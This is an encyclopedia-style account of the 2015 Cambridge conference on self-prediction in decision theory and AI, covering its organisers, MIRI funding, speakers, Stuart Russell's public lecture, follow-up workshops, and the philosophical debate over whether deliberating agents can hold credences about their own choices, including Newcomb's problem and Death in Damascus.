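# The 2015 Cambridge Conference on Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence

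## What the conference was and the question it asked

Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence was an academic conference in Cambridge, England, from 13 to 19 May 2015. Philosophers and computer scientists met to discuss agents that can predict their own decisions while still making them. Two Cambridge philosophers, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, organised it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human interests. CSER is a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival.

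Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The theory usually assumes that this uncertainty is about the outside world, such as the weather, the market or what an opponent will do. But an agent can also have beliefs about itself. Someone deciding whether to accept a job may already be fairly sure of saying yes. If the employer is a good judge of people and has noticed this, the salary on offer is probably lower than it might have been. So before choosing, the applicant already has evidence about what accepting is worth, in the form of a prediction about their own choice.

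### Place, organisers and money

The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's calendar entry, *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence*, places the conference in the Lucia Windsor Room at Newnham College, from 11am on Wednesday 13 May to 2pm on Tuesday 19 May. Ahmed's announcement to a logicians' mailing list, *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, also lists Newnham as the venue and Sunday the 17th as a day off, which leaves six days for talks. MIRI's advance notice (2015), first posted in July 2014, instead lists the Faculty of Philosophy as the venue, and CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* names the Faculty as host. The Faculty was probably the formal host, and the college supplied the room. The two are on the same street, and Ahmed, who was running the event, is the better authority on its location.

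MIRI described Ahmed and Price as the lead organisers, and after the event it also thanked Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later CSER's executive director, as a co-organiser. MIRI wrote in its *2015 in review* (2016) that it "helped organize" the conference, but its larger contribution was paying for most of it. Ahmed's CV lists a US$40,000 grant from MIRI for 2014–15, held jointly with Price, to cover all the costs of a major international conference in Cambridge in May 2015. The CV omits the conference's title, but the funder, place and month leave little doubt that it was this one. The grant was about a fortieth of the $1.58 million that MIRI raised in 2015. The Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, two charities connected with the philosophy journals *Analysis* and *Mind*, added money for graduate bursaries. Registration was free and open to anyone while places lasted.

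MIRI had a research reason to spend money on the conference. Two months afterward, its staff members Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires work on decision theory. They objected that neither of the two standard formulations describes an ideal procedure that a machine could approximate. MIRI's 2015 research agenda listed decision theory as one of four open problems under the heading of high reliability.

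### The speakers

MIRI's list of speakers is the fullest, with twenty names and affiliations in schedule order. The speakers are sorted below by home field.

| Field | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | Arif Ahmed and Huw Price (Cambridge), Julia Haas (Washington University in St. Louis), Wlodek Rabinowicz (Lund), Kenny Easwaran (Texas A&M), Preston Greene (Nanyang Technological University), Katie Steele (London School of Economics), Jenann Ismael (Arizona), H. Orri Stefánsson (Institute for Futures Studies), Reuben Stern (Wisconsin), Catrin Campbell-Moore (Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy), James Joyce (Michigan), Alan Hájek (Australian National University) |
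| University computer science | Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| MIRI and people with ties to it | Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire (MIRI), Stuart Armstrong (Oxford), Vladimir Slepnev (Google) |

Thirteen of the twenty people were philosophers, so this was mainly a philosophy conference, with a sizeable minority from outside the field. Three of MIRI's four full-time researchers came. The institute had begun the year with a research team of three and had hired LaVictoire in March. Soares was about to become its executive director. Armstrong was a MIRI research associate with a post at Oxford, and Slepnev, an engineer at Google, had attended one of MIRI's workshops. The schedule mixed the AI speakers in with the philosophers. Fallenstein spoke between Stefánsson and Stern, and Slepnev closed the conference after Hájek and Russell.

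Ahmed seems to have considered how to attract both audiences. His notice to the logicians advertised Hájek, Ismael, Joyce, Price and Steele. A second notice, *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, went to a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in AI. Its wording was almost the same, but it replaced Ismael, Price and Steele with Halpern and Russell.

The list gives confirmed speakers, some of whom may have cancelled. But MIRI last updated it on 17 May, the conference's day off, when the event was more than half over and the organisers would have known about most cancellations. The evidence is better for Soares, LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Slepnev and Armstrong, because MIRI published the titles and slides of their talks shortly after the event. All five spoke on problems from MIRI's own research agenda (Soares's title was "What is a what if?"). No archived programme, collection of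 abstracts or volume of proceedings has turned up for the other talks, so the philosophers' side of the week is known mostly from the speakers' names. Joyce and Rabinowicz discussed self-prediction in their papers, but they may have presented different material at Newnham.

### Russell's public lecture

Stuart Russell's lecture was the only part of the week with a large general audience. Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. CSER hosted the lecture on Friday 15 May at 4:15pm in the Winstanley Lecture Theatre at Trinity College. Tickets sold out in advance, and CSER's *Stuart Russell Lecture Success* (2015) reports that the room was full. Russell's abstract is in the announcement, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, on the website of CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. Stephen Hawking,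 Elon Musk and Bill Gates had recently warned about AI in the press, and some mainstream researchers dismissed the warnings. Russell proposed to argue that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required".

CSER recommended a favourable write-up by the author Calum Chace. According to Chace, Russell declined to put a date on human-level AI, but he compared pressing on without safety work because such AI is far off to driving at a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. He worried that a competent AI could do harm by acting on wrong assumptions, even without malice. He doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence safe by constraining it and preferred to work on its motivations, perhaps through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Russell also thought safety should be an ordinary part of the job, as it is in civil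 engineering, where the people who build bridges also make sure they don't fall down.

The lecture was not about self-prediction, but it took place in the same week as the conference and drew some of the same audience. MIRI counted it among six talks relevant to its agenda, saying only that it "coincided" with the rest. Russell may well have spoken twice. The lecture was on the third day, but MIRI's list places him nineteenth of twenty, which suggests he had another slot on the Monday or Tuesday. No title for a second talk survives.

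### Earlier and later meetings

Three years earlier, on 23 May 2012, Ahmed had run a smaller workshop in the same room at Newnham with philosophers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It lasted one afternoon and had four talks, none of them on AI. In *Cambridge / MIT workshop on Decision Theory, etc*, Ahmed described the subject as whether a good decision requires information about causes, or whether the statistical information that a detached spectator would use is enough. He allowed for a third possibility, that the conflict is an illusion because causation is itself a kind of evidential connection, visible only from the standpoint of someone who acts. Two of the talks came close to the theme of the 2015 conference. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden spoke on decisions that reinforce or undermine themselves, and Hare and Richard Holton spoke on determinism and the opacity of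 the future.

In the autumn of 2015 Price and Yang Liu, who had just come from Columbia University to a research post at CSER, ran a weekly graduate seminar on decision theory. In the announcement, Price (2015) hoped the seminar would get far enough to see why the philosophical issues seemed relevant to "the theoretical challenges of friendly AI", an older name for AI that can be relied on to act in human interests. The seminar began with Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and soon reached Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and Wolfgang Spohn's objections to it. Ahmed took over from Price in January 2016, again with Liu, and turned to whether degrees of belief should be sharp numbers. One of the first two readings was a paper co-written by Katie Steele, who had been on the list at Newnham. That summer CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) listed "Decision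 Theory and AI" first among its current research areas, with a workshop in preparation.

A larger sequel was held at Trinity College on 28–31 July 2017, organised by Liu, Price and Stephan Hartmann of Munich. The programme in DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists ten speakers, two of whom, Halpern and Stern, had been on the 2015 list, and has Ó hÉigeartaigh opening the proceedings. A second workshop followed in July 2018, and the third was at the Australian National University in Canberra. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) lists Spohn as a speaker and Stern as an organiser for the second, and Joyce as a speaker and Hájek as an organiser for the third. In 2021 the journal *Synthese* published a special issue on the same theme, edited by Liu, Hartmann and Price, who introduced it in *Decision Theory and the Future of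 AI* (2021).

The Newnham conference may have led to all of this, but the only evidence is that the same people kept taking part. They might have done so anyway, since they worked on the same problems and several of them worked in the same town. Some details suggest there was no such link. Price's seminar announcement came less than five months after the conference and doesn't mention it. The organisers of the 2017 workshop called it "inaugural" and the first of a series. CSER credits the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, not MIRI, with the support that time.

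### Deliberation that depends on its own forecast

According to CSER, the organisers wanted to discuss the philosophical and practical problems an agent faces when its confidence about what it will decide affects how it deliberates.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. A *utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will come about. In what follows, money stands in for utility, so a bet that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $30. The orthodox advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility. An agent may also have credences about its own choice, such as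 a credence of 0.9 that it will take a job. An *option-credence* is a credence of this kind held while the agent is still choosing.

The phrase "the credence that the outcome will come about" is ambiguous, as Newcomb's problem shows. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem to the literature around 1970, and Ahmed dates the dispute about causal information from Nozick's paper. In the problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option people take, and the agent knows all this. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of both boxes are fixed.

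| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that one should take the option whose choice would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by the credence the agent would have in it *given* that it takes the option. Taking one box would be excellent evidence that the million is there:

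- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So EDT recommends taking one box, by a very wide margin. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected payoff for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that one should take the option expected to bring about the best outcome. The choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, because the box is already full or empty. CDT therefore uses the agent's unconditional credence *p* that the million is there, which is the same for both options. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. The table gives the same result without probabilities, since the amount in the lower row is $1,000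 higher than the amount in the upper row in each column. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument.

Both arguments are short, and the arithmetic in both is correct. People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while those who take two usually leave with $1,000, so defenders of EDT ask their opponents why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality. They argue that the two-boxer was never going to find $1 million in the box, and that taking only that box would have left the two-boxer $1,000 poorer.

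R.A. Briggs argued at the 2017 workshop that cases where EDT and CDT disagree are rare in real life, and that one can often handle them by describing the problem differently. That is plausible for people, who are hard to predict to within 1%. Software is easier to predict, because anyone with a copy of a deterministic program and its inputs can run the copy and see what the original will do. Ramana Kumar, a former MIRI research associate, told the same workshop that finding the norms of good reasoning is a separate project from deciding which procedure to install in a machine. In Kumar's view, neither EDT nor CDT is a good answer to the second.

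So far the agent has made no forecast of its own. But where does a follower of CDT get *p* from? The contents of the box depend on the prediction, and the prediction nearly always matches the choice, so the agent's best guide to the box is its own guess about what it is going to do. Let *q* be its option-credence for taking one box. Then

*p* = 0.99 × *q* + 0.01 × (1 − *q*).

An agent that is 90% sure it will take one box has *q* = 0.9 and so *p* = 0.892. It values one box at $892,000 and two boxes at $893,000. Suppose it then follows CDT, leans towards taking two boxes, and notices that it is leaning that way. Its *q* drops to 0.1 and *p* drops to 0.108, so the options are now worth $108,000 and $109,000. The agent's expected winnings from either option have fallen by $784,000 just because it deliberated, although the contents of the boxes have not changed.

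In Newcomb's problem this does not change CDT's recommendation, because the gap between the options stays at $1,000 whatever the value of *q*. In problems where the predictor penalises whichever option it has forecast, however, an option looks worse the more confident the agent is of taking it, so CDT's ranking can flip during deliberation. All of this assumes that a deliberating agent has a *q*. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can have one while deliberating, a claim known as the crowding-out thesis. Hájek argues against them in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

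## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own choice while deliberating?

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, gave the crowding-out thesis its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are its main defenders, but people have used the slogan for claims of very different strength:

- An agent *cannot have* option-credences while it deliberates.
- An agent *cannot rationally have* them. It may have them, but only by making a mistake.
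- An agent *has no use for* them, so a model of its decision should leave them out.

If a deliberating agent cannot have probabilities for its own choices, then it cannot rationally have them. But an agent with no use for such probabilities might still have them, and rationally, since people have plenty of beliefs they have no use for. Hájek attacks the claim that an agent cannot rationally have these probabilities, while Spohn's best-known argument is that it has no use for them. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) applies a principle like Spohn's to game theory, where models often give each player prior probabilities for everyone's moves, including the player's own.

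The thesis covers only the agent's current choice. Other people may have credences about that choice, and Levi lets the agent have credences about its own later choices. The agent may also have conditional credences, such as a credence that it will take one box if the million is there. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent cannot give an option probability 0 or 1, from the strong thesis under dispute, that it cannot give an option any probability.

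The crowding-out thesis rules out more than option-credences, because a credence about anything correlated with the choice commits the agent to an option-credence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence *p* that the million is there fixes its option-credence *q* for taking one box, since *q* = (*p* − 0.01) / 0.98. So an agent with no *q* can have no *p* either. In Hájek's more everyday example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he thinks his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. The thesis implies that he can have no credence about whether she will worry. Defenders can accept such consequences, as Levi does. He concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem.

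### Spohn's betting argument

Decision theorists often measure credences by bets. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Their *betting rate* is the highest price they would pay divided by the prize. With a betting rate of 0.7, they would pay 40p for the £1 ticket but not £9.40 for a ticket with a £10 prize.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for one's own acts. Take a commuter who prefers the bus to walking, but would walk for anything over 50p. A friend offers tickets that pay out if the commuter walks:

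| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain from walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40p | £1 | 0.40 | 60p |
| £9.40 | £10 | 0.94 | 60p |
| 20p | 50p | 0.40 | 30p |

The first two tickets are equally attractive, since the commuter can buy either one, walk, and end up 60p richer. The 20p ticket has the same ratio of price to prize as the 40p one, but it isn't worth buying, because a gain of 30p is too small to make up for the walk. Since only the gain matters, there is no ratio at which the commuter would stop buying, and so no betting rate. If a credence just is a betting rate, the commuter has no credence about walking.

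Hájek replies that a credence is not a betting rate, and that the two differ whenever a bet interferes with the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying about it. Nobody concludes from this that he has no credence about falling asleep.

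Rabinowicz also found a hidden assumption in the argument. The two tickets, which each make a 60p profit if the commuter walks, are equally attractive only if the commuter is certain to walk after buying one. A commuter who is 90% sure of walking can expect to make 50p on the 40p ticket and lose 40p on the £9.40 one. But even the weak thesis rules out certainty about one's own act. Rabinowicz therefore tried to repair the argument on Spohn's behalf. The offer of a ticket makes the commuter more likely to walk, so it cannot measure how likely walking was before the offer. Rabinowicz accepted this, but he blamed the method of measurement and still held that the commuter can have a credence about walking.

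He also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The commuter agrees to trade a £1 ticket at a set price without knowing whether they will buy or sell it, so the deal gives them no reason to walk or to take the bus. Suppose their credence in walking is 0.3. At 40p the buyer expects to lose 10p, and at 20p the seller does. 30p is the only price at which neither side expects to lose, so a cautious commuter who has no idea which side they will get accepts only that price. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, since people usually have some idea which side they will get. But it shows that an option-credence could have some connection to betting.

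Spohn also argued, more simply, that an agent picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so the probability plays no role in the choice. Rabinowicz answers that an agent has no reason to discard a harmless credence when deliberation starts. The credence may even be useful, for instance by helping the agent avoid wasting time on an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott, that people have preferences about whether it rains even though, in standard decision theory, those preferences play no role in their choices either.

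Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that decision theory is not a theory of how deliberation proceeds and would be entirely inadequate as one. Much of the disagreement arises because Spohn is asking what makes an act the best one, while Rabinowicz's examples are about how an agent reaches a decision. An option-credence could help an agent reach a decision even if it is useless for determining which act is best.

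### Levi's argument from vacuity

Levi's argument is about what would be left for principles of choice to do. An option is *admissible* if those principles don't rule it out. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

1. Principles of rational choice sometimes rule out an option that is available to the agent.
2. Suppose that a rational agent in such a situation has option-credences.
3. It must then be certain that it will choose rationally.
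4. So it is certain that it will not take any inadmissible option.
5. An option that the agent is certain it will not take is not available to it.
6. So only admissible options are available, and the principles rule out nothing, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 again depends on a bet. An agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if it chooses *a*. Buying the ticket for any price up to £1 and choosing *a* leaves the agent no worse off than choosing *a* without the ticket. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will choose *a*.

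Hájek objects to nearly every step. Against step 3, he says that rational agents need not be certain that they will choose rationally, since they may have evidence that they sometimes choose badly. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 either, because an agent can be certain that it will choose rationally and still need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. Levi could reply that an ideal agent sees the answer at once, but then it has nothing to deliberate about, and Hájek remarks that the thesis would be "rationality crowds out deliberation". Against step 5, he argues that a diner who is certain to order the red wine is still able to order the white. And if the two wines are equally good, the principles rule out neither, yet the diner still has a real choice. The diner could toss a fair coin, and should then have a credence of ½ in each.

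The objection to step 4 is the most damaging because it applies to any agent that needs time to work out what to do. Levi did not answer it in his last long statement of the argument, which was published before Hájek's paper and dealt with Rabinowicz instead.

Rabinowicz had objected that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate unless sure of swerving. Similarly, the agent may be willing to choose *a* and buy the ticket, but not to buy the ticket if it has any doubt about choosing *a*. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi answered that such doubt cannot arise in his example, because choosing *a* with the ticket is a single option that the agent controls. If the agent has to consider the ticket separately, it is no longer deliberating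 about *a*, and Levi then allows it to have a credence about whether it will choose *a*.

In the same reply, Levi conceded a lot. He said he had always meant the argument to depend on equating credences with betting rates, and he denied that option-credences are incoherent in themselves. An agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Levi isn't entirely consistent, since he says elsewhere in the paper that standards of rational probability judgement should prohibit them. But he mostly defends the claim that an agent has no use for option-credences, and Hájek's replies target a stronger conclusion.

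### Price's conference talk

Price had defended the thesis before the Newnham conference. He argued that a deliberating agent has, from its own point of view, no evidence about what it will choose, and that its authority over its own acts overrides any forecast of them. Hájek thinks the agent can have more evidence than onlookers do, so they have more reason to lack a credence about its choice than it does. Onlookers may also know about the agent's past choices, but only the agent can notice its slight leaning towards the red wine.

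Price's talk at Newnham, "What Ramsey Got Right", is known from a footnote in Hájek's paper. The title refers to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who showed in 1926 how to define degrees of belief by the bets a person would take. According to Hájek, Price suggested that a deliberating agent may have option-credences after all, but that they are "muted" and play no part in guiding the decision. Hájek adds John Cusbert's comparison of deliberation to a clutch that disengages these credences from action.

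Hájek welcomed Price's suggestion as a retreat, since muted credences are still credences. He also doubted that it was stable. Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a credence because of what it does, and on that view it is hard to see what makes a muted credence a credence. Hájek is right that the suggestion is a retreat from the claim that an agent cannot have option-credences. But it is very close to what Levi had already said in 2007, so it is a smaller retreat than Hájek implies.

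Hájek thanks the conference audience in his paper, so he probably presented some of this material in Cambridge, but no record confirms the title of his talk there. On 21 May, two days after the conference closed, he gave a talk in Oxford called "Deliberation welcomes prediction". Its abstract still lists Price among the thesis's supporters.

### Credence gaps and the toast question

One of Hájek's main complaints is that the crowding-out thesis makes credences change at times when the agent has gained no evidence. Suppose someone has a credence of ½ on Monday that they will order red wine on Friday. According to the thesis, this credence disappears when they pick up the menu on Friday, and a new one appears once they have decided. But credences are supposed to change only in response to evidence, and picking up the menu is not evidence about what they will drink.

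Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in an agent's credences are normal. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she doesn't have a new one yet. Any reasoner that takes time to update will have such gaps, and Liu and Price describe deliberation as updating about what one will do.

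The comparison shows that a gap in credence need not be a serious problem for probability theory. But Marple has found new evidence, while the diner has only picked up a menu. Liu and Price accept this difference and explain it with the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind, and your answer about the rain is also your answer about your belief. Moran thinks transparency applies to action too, because an agent normally settles "what will I do?" by settling "what shall I do?"

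To illustrate this, Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast. Every morning the owner asks whether the guest will have toast today, and whether they expect to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a forecast. The guest keeps forecasting toast and then not ordering it. After a week the owner sarcastically asks, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to order toast today?" According to Liu and Price, the second half of this question repeats the first, because the guest finds out whether they will order toast by deciding.

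The example is a good argument against forecasting instead of deciding, because predicting that you will order toast does not order it. It is weaker evidence that the guest has no forecast. By the end of the week, the guest knows their own record as well as the owner does. They can reasonably look at the menu and think "I never do order it", but they still have to choose what to order.

*Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, April 2026 draft) argues for this kind of coexistence, although its target is the broader Kantian idea that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. Hieronymi agrees with Moran that the two questions are different and that no amount of predicting adds up to a decision. But suppose a close friend whose judgement you trust tells you that you will end up adopting a child. You are now confident that you will, although you don't yet see the reasons in the way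 your friend expects you to. As you deliberate and start to see them, you don't need to suspend your confidence. If anything, it grows, because your friend turns out to know you well. This is a better test than the toast example because the forecast comes from someone else, so it can't really be your own decision.

Liu and Price also consider a more modest explanation, that people can't attend to a forecast and a choice at once. They imagine one machine that decides by tossing an internal coin and can think about the coin while it spins, and another that has to unplug its own processor and toss that. Only the second is unable to think about its choice while making it. If people are like the second machine, the crowding-out thesis is true of them, but only because of how they are built. The comparison is a little strained, because tossing a coin isn't much like choosing. *Physical grounds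 for causal perspectivalism* (2020) takes up Liu and Price's question for simple learning machines and makes the similar point that an observer can give equal probabilities to the actions of a machine that acts at random, but that the machine hardly controls those actions.

### Is the dispute about words?

Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is terminological. Their main example, in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), is James Joyce, who was listed as a speaker at Newnham. Joyce presents himself as an opponent of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and has written that deliberation "mandates" prediction.

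In Joyce's account, an intention is partly a belief about what one will do, and such beliefs justify themselves. The commuter's confidence that they will decide to walk is itself evidence that they will, so it isn't wishful thinking for that confidence to rise as walking comes to look better. Ramsey would have described the same process as forming an intention and kept the word "belief" for what comes afterwards. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to walk, so I should walk" is a fallacy, and he calls the probabilities of acts "a kind of epiphenomena", which is nearly Levi's phrase.

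The diagnosis is mostly convincing as applied to Joyce and Levi, though Liu and Price note one remaining difference. Joyce says that a deliberating agent *need not* match its beliefs about its own acts to its track record. Liu and Price find this too weak, because on Moran's account the agent cannot do so while it deliberates.

Katia Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), a comment on Hájek published alongside his paper that December, replaces "can't" with "shouldn't". It describes someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. In a second version, the person always keeps such resolutions but has to win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner could also treat the cases alike but would be mistaken to, because sticking to the training is up to them and winning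 the lottery isn't. She adds that the runner shouldn't ignore the 30% record, since it shows that the training will be hard and that they should plan for it, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should arrange some support. She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction.

But keeping up the training takes months of later choices, and Levi allows credences about later choices. Someone can accept all of Vavova's advice to the runner and still hold that an agent has no credence about the choice it is making now. Her cases show that predicting one's own behavior is useful in planning, which neither side denied.

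Liu and Price disagree with Hájek about more than words. They could redescribe some of his examples, such as the job candidate who becomes more likely to accept when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, as cases of a half-formed intention. But Hájek also thinks that an agent may use its past choices as evidence while it deliberates, and Liu and Price say that deliberation crowds out this kind of evidence. On Hájek's view, an agent that has always taken one box in Newcomb's problem would have a high *q*, and so a high *p*. Liu and Price think it has to choose without using that record to judge whether the million is in the box.

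## How self-prediction affects Newcomb-like problems

If an agent does have option-credences, they change as it thinks, and the values of its options may change with them. *Deliberational dynamics* is a model of this process. The agent evaluates each option, becomes more confident that it will take the one that looks better, and then re-evaluates the options with its new credences. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the model in the 1980s, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later built it into their versions of CDT.

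### Death in Damascus

The standard example is an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper retold in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there, because the appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death keeps an appointment book and that its entries are reliable predictions made weeks ahead.

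Suppose that Death will be in whichever city the man chooses with probability 0.9. Survival is worth 100 to him, death is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo costs 8. Let *p* be his option-credence for going to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. CDT uses this figure for both options, since nothing he does now can change the book. He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round:

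- Stay in Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 10 + 80*p*.
- Go to Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 8 = 82 − 80*p*.

If he starts at *p* = 0.2, Aleppo is worth 66 and Damascus 26, so he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo. At *p* = 0.7, the values are reversed. They are equal only at *p* = 0.45, where each city is worth 46. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which he has no reason to revise his credences further.

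Whether he gets there depends on how much he revises at each step. In the table below, he moves *p* by a fixed amount for every point by which one city beats the other.

| Change in *p* per point | Successive values of *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.36, 0.396, 0.418 |
| 0.01 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.36, 0.504, 0.418 |
| 0.0125 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 |

With small steps he approaches 0.45 steadily. With larger ones he overshoots, and in the last row he never stops changing his mind. All three follow Skyrms's requirement that deliberation should "seek the good", which means that an agent becomes more confident that it will choose an act only if the act looks better than the agent's current expectation for the whole decision. Armendt (2019) states in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that an agent that revises continuously is certain to reach the equilibrium in this problem,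 and that one that revises in steps will reach it if the steps shrink suitably over time.

Newcomb's problem has no such instability. Under CDT, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the agent expects to do. An agent that follows CDT therefore becomes increasingly confident that it will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty.

The dynamics also lets defenders of CDT answer a well-known counterexample by the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is considering shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot, but a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss. At first, Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she doubts that she has the lesion, and CDT favours shooting. Egan thinks that shooting would plainly be irrational, because she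 should expect to miss. Armendt replies that Egan has applied CDT's advice from the start of Mary's deliberation to a later stage. Once she is confident that she will shoot, she also expects to miss, and CDT then favours not shooting.

This answers the objection as Egan states it. But if Mary reaches an equilibrium, shooting and not shooting are equally good by CDT's standard, so she may still shoot.

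### Choosing at an equilibrium

The man in Damascus has to spend tomorrow somewhere, even if he is indifferent about where. Joyce says he should *pick*, which means settling on one of several equally good acts without regard to their utilities, as people do with identical tins on a shelf. The pick has to be irrevocable, because Damascus starts to look worse as soon as the man leans towards it, and if he went on deliberating he would keep returning to the equilibrium.

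Joyce argues this in a chapter of Ahmed's *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection of ten new essays. Five are by people on the Newnham speakers' list: Ahmed, Joyce, Preston Greene, Reuben Stern, and Huw Price writing with Yang Liu. The book is not the conference's proceedings, and its acknowledgments do not mention the event.

A case that Ahmed published in 2014 shows the trouble with picking. Someone offers to sell the man a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, which he could toss to decide between the cities. Tossing it gives him an even chance of survival, which is worth 50, and an even chance of having to travel, which subtracts 4 on average. The toss is therefore worth 46 wherever Death is. At the equilibrium each city is also worth 46, so according to CDT he must not pay even a penny for the coin. But if Death predicts picks as well as he predicts other choices, people who pick Damascus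 average 10 and people who pick Aleppo average 2, while people who toss the coin average 46.

Joyce thinks the urge to buy the coin comes from confusing this decision with another, in which the man first decides whether to use the coin and, if he doesn't, picks a city later. CDT does favour the coin in that case, because the later pick is a future event and the man should take into account that Death has probably foreseen it. Gallow, a self-described lapsed causal decision theorist, accepts the distinction in the review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, but cannot see why it should matter. In both decisions the man finishes deliberating, and then a process that tends to lead him to Death takes over. If that is a good reason to avoid leaving the pick until later today, it is hard to see why it is no reason a moment before he picks.

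Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests that CDT can recommend paying for the coin if the options are really two ways of breaking a tie, one predictable and one not. This advice is more sensible, but to accept it, causal decision theorists must abandon Joyce's verdict and say that going to Damascus was never quite one of the options.

Recent work has focused on cases where the agent also has a safe option. In the Frustrater, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take a box, that box is empty and the other contains $100. If the predictor expected the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever the agent's credences, the expected values of the two boxes average $50, so at least one box always looks better than the envelope, even though agents who take a box nearly always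 get nothing. Deliberation makes this worse, because the agent becomes certain that it won't take the envelope.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that the envelope is appealing only because of a dislike of risk, which CDT can accommodate. In the paper's example, the agent squares the probability of getting at least a given amount, which makes uncertain gains count for less. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and 0.25 for each box, a box is worth $31.25 to it, which is less than the envelope.

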